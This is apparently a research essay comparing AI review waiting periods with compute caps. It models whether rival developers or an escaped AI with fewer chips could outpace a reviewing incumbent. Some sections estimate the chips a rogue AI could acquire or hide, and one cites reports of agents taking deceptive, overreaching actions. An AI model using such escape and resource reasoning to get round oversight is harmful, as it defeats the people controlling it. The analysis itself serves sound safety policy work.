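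If that model is right, a rule about which AI may do research causes no delay, because better AI researchers wouldn't have sped up progress. A compute cap would still cause a delay. If a company cut its computing for capabilities by a factor of 4.4 and its supply of chips tripled every year, it would need about 16 months to grow back to its old level, and its progress would eventually run about that far behind. A cap therefore delays progress by roughly a year whether or not software can improve itself quickly, while a waiting period causes a long delay only if it can.

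### Waits compared with caps

That difference doesn't necessarily favor caps. If there is no explosion to slow down, a waiting period does little good or harm. Lifland and colleagues see this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a rule that would hardly affect them if they are right.

The two rules also add time at different stages. A cap slows research from the first day, even while people still do most of it. A waiting period has little effect then, because a somewhat older model is almost as useful to a human researcher. It adds more delay as AI takes over the work and as the difference between a new model and a 60-day-old one grows. A waiting period therefore allows faster progress than a cap at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

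Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, because they think moving too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI would make each extra month of safety research more productive. A cap at a constant percentage adds most of its time early, when they think it is least useful. If they are right, the four months added by a waiting period could be worth more than a third as much as the year added by a cap, but nobody has published a calculation of how much more.

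Late delay is also the most dangerous kind for an incumbent in a race, because waiting for review sets the incumbent back most in the months when an unreviewed loop would be running fastest.

Lifland and Dean slightly prefer caps but say this may well change. They consider the two rules so close in value that they would support whichever proved significantly easier to pass.

Another weakness of caps is that a company can quickly undo them by moving chips back from customers or safety research. Forethought makes this objection to a different proposal by the AI Futures Project, an agreement between the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while both kept building data centers. By 2033 they would have about 100 times as much computing. If the agreement then broke down, the intelligence explosion would go about 25 times as fast, and what might have taken a year would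 take a couple of weeks.

Ending a 60-day wait frees up much less than lifting a cap on research chips. The developer can immediately use models up to 60 days newer, but it gains no extra chips. An incumbent might see the larger reserve under a cap as an advantage, since it could switch those chips back to research if a challenger appeared. But the reserve would also make a developer more dangerous if it abandoned the cap out of fear or lost control of its chips.

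The delay also depends on when a rule starts. Lifland and colleagues are confident that companies should slow down aggressively once AI can do all their coding, but they disagree about whether to do so now. Starting early mostly adds time before that point and less to the takeoff afterward, so its value depends on which period is riskier. They all favor trying moderate versions immediately, because companies and regulators would learn how to run them.

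### How long a wait should be

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one that a company has adopted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of Claude models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total.

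Häggström's calculation assumes that research halts for the 14 days, with no progress and no unused improvements building up for later. He says he chose these assumptions to favor Anthropic. Under the actual rule, research continues with the previous model, and the published estimates of the delay are less than half as large as his, at about four weeks from Lifland and 37 days from Gould and Bostock. These lower estimates support his criticism more strongly than his own does.

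Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's first essay as a plan to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85. The Project's figures suggest about 78, if review adds four weeks of delay to a six-month takeoff. Häggström would be unlikely to object to this correction, because he thinks the driver has to stop.

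Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. He relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful practice is workable, some people choose to work there because of it, and other companies adopt the practice to compete for them. He says this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, though being ahead also speeds up the field. By this reasoning, Anthropic could persuade fewer companies with a long wait that lost it the lead than with a short one that they could easily copy.

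This is a reasonable argument for starting with 14 days, but not for staying there. The argument depends on other companies copying the wait and on everyone lengthening it later. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values the practice it would give, but he recommends a wait longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei would accept those longer waits if his competitors had to do the same. Häggström objects most to this condition, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. The delay estimates can't settle this disagreement, but they show that a company adopting a short wait alone loses little of its lead, since four weeks is a small part of a lead measured in months. Fear of losing the race is therefore a weak reason to reject a 14-day wait, though a much better one to hesitate over nine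 months.

How much a nine-month wait would slow progress depends on how fast the unreviewed loop runs. If software would otherwise double every 30 days, the steady-pace formula gives a slowdown factor of 4.3 with λ at 1, or 2.3 with λ at 0.3. These factors are only about twice those for a 60-day wait, although the wait is four and a half times as long.

The table below compares the published delays with the calculated ones. Converting a published delay into a slowdown factor requires an assumption about how long progress would take without the rule. For the AI Futures Project's figures, the table assumes six months, from January 2027 to July 2027, which is the Project's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI according to Bodkin. For Gould and Bostock's figures, it assumes one year, because superintelligence comes later. All the slowdown factors in the table are calculated from these assumptions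 or the formulas above, not taken from published results.

| Rule | Delay | Slowdown factor (calculated) | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day halt after 30 days of machine work | 10 days per round | 1.33 | Calculated |
| Ten-day halt after 3 days of machine work | 10 days per round | 4.3 | Calculated |
| Ten-day halt after 0.3 days of machine work | 10 days per round | 34 | Calculated |
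| 60-day wait, software otherwise doubling every 30 days | 11 to 30 days per doubling | 1.4 to 2 | Calculated |
| Nine-month wait, software otherwise doubling every 30 days | 38 to 99 days per doubling | 2.3 to 4.3 | Calculated |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | 1.1 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | 1.35 | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to nearly all white-collar work | 1.15 for white-collar work | Lifland |
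| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to nearly all white-collar work | 1.6 to 1.8 for white-collar work | Lifland |
| One six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 1.01 to 1.02 | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap | About a year | 3 | Dean and Larsen |

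## Estimating how fast a challenger with fewer chips can go

Even without human review, a challenger needs chips to test ideas, run its AI researchers and train each new model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to final training runs for models it released. The shares at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, were about 12% and 23%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. A challenger can skip much of this exploration by copying a leader, but to overtake the leader it has to do its own.

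### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a company has hundreds of ideas for improving its training data and enough chips to test ten a week. One test in ten succeeds, so it finds one improvement a week. Then it adds a thousand AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. If they can predict which ideas will fail, half of the tests might succeed, and the company would find five improvements a week. Without those predictions, it would need to run 40 more tests a week to find that many. But even perfect predictions would yield only ten improvements a week. To find more, the researchers would have to make the tests smaller so that more fit on the same chips.

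The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises the computing it uses per researcher. When σ is above 1, adding labor can keep speeding up research on the same chips. When σ is below 1, the chips set a maximum speed that no amount of labor can exceed, which is called a compute bottleneck. When σ is exactly 1, as in Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula, there is no maximum, but each tenfold increase in labor multiplies research speed by the same modest factor.

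In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if σ is below 1, AI improving itself on a fixed number of chips can set off an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, as in models that leave out experiments. If σ is exactly 1, the outcome depends on r multiplied by labor's share of research. If computing's share is two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending at AI companies, the central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues used fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

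Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from salaries, chip rental prices and the computing available per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first calculation treats all computing as equally useful. Chips became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by raising computing per employee even more steeply, which gives a σ of 2.58. That value would mean labor and computing can easily replace each other.

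The second calculation counts only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading models take 100 times as much of it to train. An experiment using 1% of a leading model's training compute then costs ten times as much as before. In the data, the cost of such experiments rose faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. They evidently couldn't replace the experiments with more staff. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

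The two answers differ only because one assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the model and the other doesn't. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result so much.

The data also include only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it were constant, because the method uses only changes. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second version depends on that number. Wu's later estimates with Denain suggest that the ratio is much higher than a third and varies between companies.

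### Davidson's case for a late bottleneck

Tom Davidson had answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed out that σ between labor and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, and labor and computing carried equal weight, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold from today's rate. Small changes in σ greatly change this maximum.

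| σ | Maximum speed of software progress on today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software involved. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best researcher instead of the typical one.

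When better algorithms double software efficiency, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could respond that only near-frontier experiments count, and the number of those stays fixed. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, since fewer experiments should then have slowed progress however many people the companies hired. It is less of a problem for a σ of 0.7, because rapid hiring could have made up for the drop in experiments.

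The maximum also depends on the starting point. A company with today's chips and a single slow researcher could apply the same formula and wrongly conclude that no number of geniuses would make it more than six times as fast. Companies have added chips much faster than staff, so they may now be short of labor, in which case the true maximum is higher than the one in the table.

Davidson's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, a range in which a bottleneck would hardly show until research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. The wide range is appropriate because the estimate rests largely on conversations about what researchers might do with an unprecedented workforce.

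At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that computing power is the only input to research. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its computing power will grow more slowly toward 2030. In this model, that slowdown alone means that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The progress of a challenger with a fixed stock of chips would also slow over time, however good its AI researchers became.

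### More researchers or better ones

Chips also limit how many AI researchers a developer can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways better AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

Earlier models let efficiency and capability make up for each other, so that enough weak researchers equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would add up to the researcher who led OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks, but the same chips can't run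 any more AI researchers to do them.

Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff has grown, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, barely above 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, if research tasks are distributed by length as METR's test tasks are. The resulting r is 3.45, well above 1.

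Both estimates are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different inputs. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs, and both passed the threshold in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it tests whether the loop could accelerate if those chips were not a constraint. The 80% result is more useful for judging a challenger, because efficiency is probably the factor that limits the loop, and a challenger that can't get more chips depends on it to run more AI researchers.

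Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure that rate directly.

It would take a controlled trial to settle whether more thinking can replace experiments, because companies have always added staff and chips at the same time. A developer could randomly assign research teams to different budgets. Some teams would get the normal number of AI researchers and the normal number of chips for experiments, some would get ten times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments, and some would get the normal number of researchers with a tenth of the chips. After a few months, the developer would test every team's improvements in the same large training run. If the teams with extra researchers found many more improvements that worked at full scale, that would show that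 thinking can replace experiments, while finding hardly any more would show that it can't. Only a few companies could afford the final test, which would need a frontier-sized run, and the result would hold only for the range of budgets tested.

### What a tenth of the chips does to progress

Even if thinking can replace experiments, a challenger with few chips is still at a disadvantage, because its AI researchers run on chips too. With a tenth of the incumbent's chips, it can run a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the researchers. The argument about bottlenecks is mostly about how fast any unreviewed loop can go. A shortage of chips slows the challenger whether or not thinking can replace experiments, and a short calculation shows by how much.

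Compare two developers at the same level of capability, one of which has k times fewer chips for experiments, AI researchers and training. Neither gets any more. Measure capability by effective compute, E, and think of training as one continuous process in which each day's computing, T, adds to E in proportion to that day's software efficiency, S. The growth rate of capability is then:

growth rate of E = T × S / E

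Software improves according to the same growth law as before, except that research effort now depends on the chips available, K:

growth rate of S = c × K^α × S^(−β)

The exponent α is the elasticity of research effort to computing. At α = 0.6, ten times as many chips produce about four times as much research effort. As before, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When T is constant, capability and software end up growing at the same rate. If capability grew faster than software, S / E would fall and slow capability growth, and if it grew more slowly, S / E would rise and speed it up.

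Let N be the slowdown factor, so that the smaller developer's capability grows N times more slowly. Both have the same E, and the smaller one trains with T / k, so by the first equation its software must be k / N times as efficient as the larger one's. It has had to make up for some of its missing chips with better software. By the second equation, its research is slower for two reasons. It has k times fewer chips, which costs a factor of k^α, and it has already used up more of the easy ideas, which costs a factor of (k / N)^β. Therefore:

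N = k^α × (k / N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = k^((α + β) / (1 + β))

With α at 0.6, β at 1 and a tenth of the chips, N is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. At any given capability, the smaller developer's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the larger developer's, but its progress is about a sixth as fast. If ideas got harder to find very quickly (a very large β), better software could hardly compensate for having fewer chips, and N would approach 10. If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), N would be k^α, or about 4.

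Simulations give a similar result when they use a version of the AI Futures Project's model modified to treat training this way. A tenfold cut slows the takeoff about sixfold in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a company's coding, the median slowdown falls to about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving today. The model's value for α, which comes from a poll of AI researchers, also matters.

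Treating training as a continuous process is important here because many forecasting models handle a sudden loss of chips badly. They multiply all the computing a developer has ever used for training by its latest software efficiency. If the modeller cuts that total, the developer instantly becomes less capable, although it still has its best model. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new discovery counts as improving training runs that finished years ago, which makes the loss seem to do little harm. The continuous version is also flawed, because it favors the smaller developer by assuming that developer never has to train a new model from scratch.

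An escaped AI would at first progress more slowly than the formula suggests, because it was trained on the incumbent's chips and must now improve with far fewer. Immediately after a tenfold cut in chips, its capability grows ten times more slowly, rather than the six times the formula gives, and the pace recovers only once software has become several times as efficient. A developer that has always had few chips has already been through this adjustment.

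For a challenger with a hundredth of the chips, the same values of α and β give a slowdown by a factor of about 40. This estimate is much less reliable because it assumes that α stays at 0.6 over a hundredfold range, and even a tenfold cut strains that assumption. The slowdown could be larger if the challenger can't run some experiments at all, or smaller if it learns to work with tiny ones.

Other plausible values also change the estimate. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's forecast, r starts at 1.2, so the smaller developer's better software slightly helps its research instead of hindering it. A tenfold cut in chips then slows research by a factor of about 3.8, and a hundredfold cut by a factor of about 14.

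### The chips an escaped AI might have

In 2024, METR examined rogue replication, in which AI agents obtain their own money and chips and run growing numbers of copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. But running copies takes far less computing than training a successor, and the scenario didn't require a rogue AI to match a well-funded company or hold even 5% of the world's chips. A holding that large would also be hard to keep secret, and would become harder to enlarge once sellers and governments were watching for it.

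No real case shows how many chips an escaped AI could hold. In its June 2026 progress report, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Any estimate of k for an escaped AI therefore has to start from budgets and comparisons.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match a set of chips in peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and development, so 870,000 is a reasonable figure for a leading developer's research at that time.

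Denain and Wu assume that a comparable chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, $100 million a year pays for 3,800 to 7,600 chips, and k is between about 115 and 230. A budget of $1 billion a year reduces k to between 11 and 23. Actual prices may be higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another.

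Having many chips also makes an AI easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centers, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. An escaped AI with that much computing power would still have a k of about 11. It could spread its chips over many places to attract less attention, but that would make them much less useful for a large training run, in which chips have to exchange data constantly.

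Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips people can obtain against a government's wishes. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be nearly enough for a leading developer's research, but the chips went to many buyers, and networks of companies and traders were involved in smuggling them. An AI working alone and in hiding would probably obtain far fewer.

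An escaped AI would also have to keep acquiring chips to avoid falling further behind. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If an incumbent's computing power grows that fast and the challenger's stays the same, k quadruples each year and the slowdown roughly triples. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An escaped AI with $100 million a year would be spending at about a 400th of that rate.

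### The chips a reckless developer has

A reckless American company would have far more chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Even the smallest of these had more than a third of OpenAI's total, and the estimated ranges for the largest companies overlap. If one of the leading companies abandoned human review, a shortage of chips would hardly slow it down.

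Individual Chinese companies are much further behind. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods that ran into 2025, which puts k at about 35 for MiniMax and 23 for Z.ai. These are small companies, but the leading ones describe a similar gap. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing.

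A Chinese government that pooled its companies' chips would be a far stronger challenger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, as the smuggling report estimates, China has around two million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing as the whole Chinese AI industry. A pooled Chinese effort would therefore have had about as much computing as the largest American developer at the end of 2025, though it would have had to take chips from nearly every other use.

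| Challenger, at the end of 2025 | k, compared with OpenAI's research computing | Slowdown with α = 0.6 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped AI with $100 million a year | 115 to 230 | 45 to 78 |
| Escaped AI with $1 billion a year | 11 to 23 | 7 to 12 |
| Escaped AI with as many chips as the Horinger site | 11 | 7 |
| MiniMax | 35 | 17 |
| Z.ai | 23 | 12 |
| SpaceXAI, half its chips on research | 2.8 | 2.3 |
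| All Chinese companies together, half their chips on research | About 1 | None |

The slowdowns are calculated from the formula, which is less reliable when k is far above 10. The table assumes that the incumbent uses its chips freely. If it accepted a compute cap and cut the share of its chips used for research from 50% to 15%, every k would fall by a factor of about 3.3.

China's position may worsen before it improves. Its share of the world's AI computing has been falling, while *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world total grows about 3.3-fold a year. Chinese chipmakers are short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei finds that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

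### Why followers keep up better than the formula predicts

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that the gap between the best Chinese and American models has stayed roughly constant on Epoch's capabilities index, whereas MiniMax and Z.ai should be falling far behind if they really advanced 12 to 17 times more slowly than OpenAI.

Part of the explanation is that these companies' supply of chips is growing, whereas the formula holds it fixed. They are also less capable than the leaders, so they still have easier improvements to make. Above all, the formula assumes that each developer discovers everything for itself, but followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, and learn from a competitor's release that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months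 of its release.

A challenger can also train its models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this makes computing several times as productive, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it. If distillation tripled the productivity of a challenger's chips, a k of 10 would effectively fall to 3.3, and the slowdown would fall from 6.3 to 2.6. The benefit is smaller when leaders keep their best models to themselves. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a model still seems to need a lot of its own trial and error to learn to reason across many kinds of task.

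Copying therefore helps a challenger much more while it is catching up than when it tries to overtake the leader. Once it has caught up, it has no better model to learn from and must use its own chips for exploration, so copying no longer offsets any of its chip shortage.

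## Judging whether the challenger closes the gap

When the incumbent and the challenger are equally capable, the challenger pulls ahead only if its shortage of chips slows it less than human review slows the incumbent.

### How many chips make up for review

Let F be the incumbent's slowdown factor from review. Let N be the challenger's slowdown factor from having k times fewer chips for experiments, AI researchers and training. With α at 0.6 and β at 1, the formula for a chip shortage becomes N = k^0.8. The two developers advance equally fast when N equals F, which happens when:

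k = F^1.25

| Slowdown from review | Chip advantage that cancels it, with α = 0.6 and β = 1 | The same, with Davidson and Houlden's middle values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 5.7 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 9.4 times | 22 times |
| 10 | 18 times | 53 times |

The AI Futures Project's figures imply a slowdown of roughly 1.7 for a 60- to 90-day wait. The chip advantage has to be larger than the slowdown because ten times as many chips don't make research ten times as fast.

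In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, a chip shortage slows progress less, so the incumbent needs a larger advantage to cancel the same slowdown. But a waiting period also sets the incumbent back less in that case, so any estimate has to include both effects.

### Three races

Suppose software would double every 30 days without review. The numbers in brackets use Davidson and Houlden's middle values for both developers.

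| Race | Challenger's slowdown | Incumbent's slowdown | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI with 1% of the incumbent's chips, against a 60-day wait | 40 (14) | 2 (1.4) | Incumbent |
| Rival developer with a ninth of the chips, against a 60-day wait | 5.8 (3.6) | 2 (1.4) | Incumbent |
| Challenger with equal chips, against a ten-day halt after every 30 days of machine work | 1 | 1.33 | Challenger |

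The rogue AI advances at a twentieth to a tenth of the incumbent's speed, so it falls behind even if it starts as an exact copy of the incumbent's best model. To keep pace, it would need about two-fifths of the incumbent's research chips. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 366,000 H100-equivalents, or more than four data centers the size of Huawei's at Horinger.

A much faster loop could also reverse the result, but software would have to double every seven or eight hours before a 60-day wait set the incumbent back as much as the missing chips set back the rogue AI. If the incumbent instead stopped all work for those 60 days, the rogue AI would start to gain on the incumbent once the machine work in a round took less than a day and a half.

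The second race is closer, and its outcome depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. If the incumbent waits 60 days for review, the rival starts to gain when unreviewed software would double every three or four days. If the wait is nine months, the rival starts to gain at a doubling time of 12 to 18 days. Davidson and Houlden's middle forecast has software doubling in about 11 days just after full automation. If they are right, an incumbent with nine times the rival's chips could wait 60 days at that point without the rival gaining on it, but not nine months.

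In the third race, the challenger gains on the incumbent no matter how short the halts are, as long as its unreviewed rounds go as well as the incumbent's reviewed ones, but they may not. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, October 2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a quarter of the challenger's rounds failed and had to be repeated, it would lose as much time as the incumbent loses to a ten-day halt after 30 days of work. If the machine work took only three days, more than three-quarters of the unreviewed rounds would have to fail for the challenger to lose as much time as the incumbent loses to the same halt.

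### What a head start is worth

A faster challenger that starts behind still needs time to catch up. Let L be the time an unreviewed loop on the incumbent's chips would need to get from the challenger's level to the incumbent's. Suppose the same loop would then need a further time, t, to reach the level where the two meet. The incumbent takes F × t to get there. The challenger takes N × (L + t), because it has more ground to cover. Setting these equal gives:

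time to catch up = F × N × L / (F − N)

If both sides have equal chips and review slows research by a factor of 1.33, the challenger takes four times L to catch up. If review slows research by a factor of 4.3, the challenger takes 1.3 times L. If N is larger than F, the challenger never catches up.

An independent developer's measured lag depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. As of May 2026, its newer comparison found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

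Estimates for a single model vary too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) estimates six months for the same model using Epoch's index, where an American model had passed Kimi's score in April. The gap may also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

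All these figures compare released models, so the distance to an incumbent's best internal model could be greater.

Four months is close to the delay a legal waiting period would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch a six-month takeoff to between 9.5 and 11 months, on the AI Futures Project's figures. A challenger with equal chips that started four months behind would finish about ten months after the incumbent started, so the race would be roughly tied. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the incumbent would finish about three months ahead.

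A challenger with fewer chips does much worse, even over a short race. With a ninth of the chips, it would need almost five years to make the same progress if it had to make every discovery itself.

A challenger that copies the leader's model has no gap to close. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that the theft of an automated researcher would erase America's lead just when the leading companies needed that lead to proceed cautiously. To show how weak these companies' security is, Harjas describes how a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

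A waiting period makes such a theft more valuable, because the thief could start using the newest model up to 60 days before its victim could. A rogue AI with few chips would soon lose this advantage, but a government with many chips could keep it.

### Why the lead can widen without anyone slowing down

Suppose two developers have equal chips and neither reviews its research. The follower takes the same path as the leader and stays one month behind, but the leader's advantage in software efficiency depends on how much progress it makes in a month. Monthly progress changes over time, depending on r, the returns to software research.

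| r | Leader's advantage at its first doubling | Leader's advantage after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2 times | 1.04 times |

(These figures assume λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month.)

When r is above 1, a one-month lead gives the leader a growing advantage. The leader can run more AI researchers and AI defenders than the follower, even though the follower reaches every level exactly a month later. When r is below 1, the advantage nearly vanishes.

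The lead also shrinks as software approaches its physical limits, because the leader slows down while the follower is still improving quickly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits. They expect better chip designs to add about six more, and producing more chips to add about five.

If the follower survives until then, it can catch up in software without ever being faster. The race would then depend on hardware, where the advantages may differ. Davidson and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion that includes chip production would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and lighter regulation. So America's lead in chips is most useful if the race ends while software is still improving quickly.

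### The argument from nine times the chips

Parrack mainly argues that the United States has room to slow down because its important advantage over China is in chips, where it leads by several years, rather than in research, where it leads by only a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, put the ratio at ten and said it was growing.

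The advantage of one company over another is smaller. Parrack puts a leading American company's computing power at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, and estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The k^0.8 formula gives 2.7, partly because it also includes the effect of having fewer chips for training. If software would otherwise double every 30 days, a 60-day wait would slow research by a factor of 1.4 to 2, canceling much of the advantage on either estimate.

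Parrack suggests that America could match China's pace of research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could give research twice as much computing power as China does and widen its lead.

Human review means both options require more chips, because the same chips achieve less. Suppose China used half its chips for research. Matching China's pace would take about 13% of all American AI chips if review slowed American research by a factor of 2, about half if it slowed research by a factor of 6, and nearly all by a factor of 10.

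Parrack argues that the spare chips would also let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if Chinese models became as good as American ones. These could include several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field. If China used half its computing for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing left over as China.

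This figure counts the American research effort only once. If four companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would fall to about 14. More seriously, a numerical advantage may not be enough, given Byrnes's point that destroying is often easier than protecting.

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its chips and the United States couldn't. Parrack's figures imply that this would hardly matter, since any leading American company could match half of China's computing with a small fraction of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing as the whole Chinese AI industry, which implies that OpenAI would need about half of its computing to match half of China's.

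An incumbent that kept human review would then have only its head start to protect it. This is the strongest of the three objections, because the incumbent would lose its chip advantage even if China obtained no extra chips.

The second objection is that export controls might fail while America slows down. If review slows American research by a factor of 6, America's nine-to-one lead in chips leaves no margin. At a factor of 2 the margin is wide, because China would need almost four times its present chips to reach the break-even ratio of 2.4. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei suggests that China can't soon make that many itself, so it would more likely buy or smuggle American ones.

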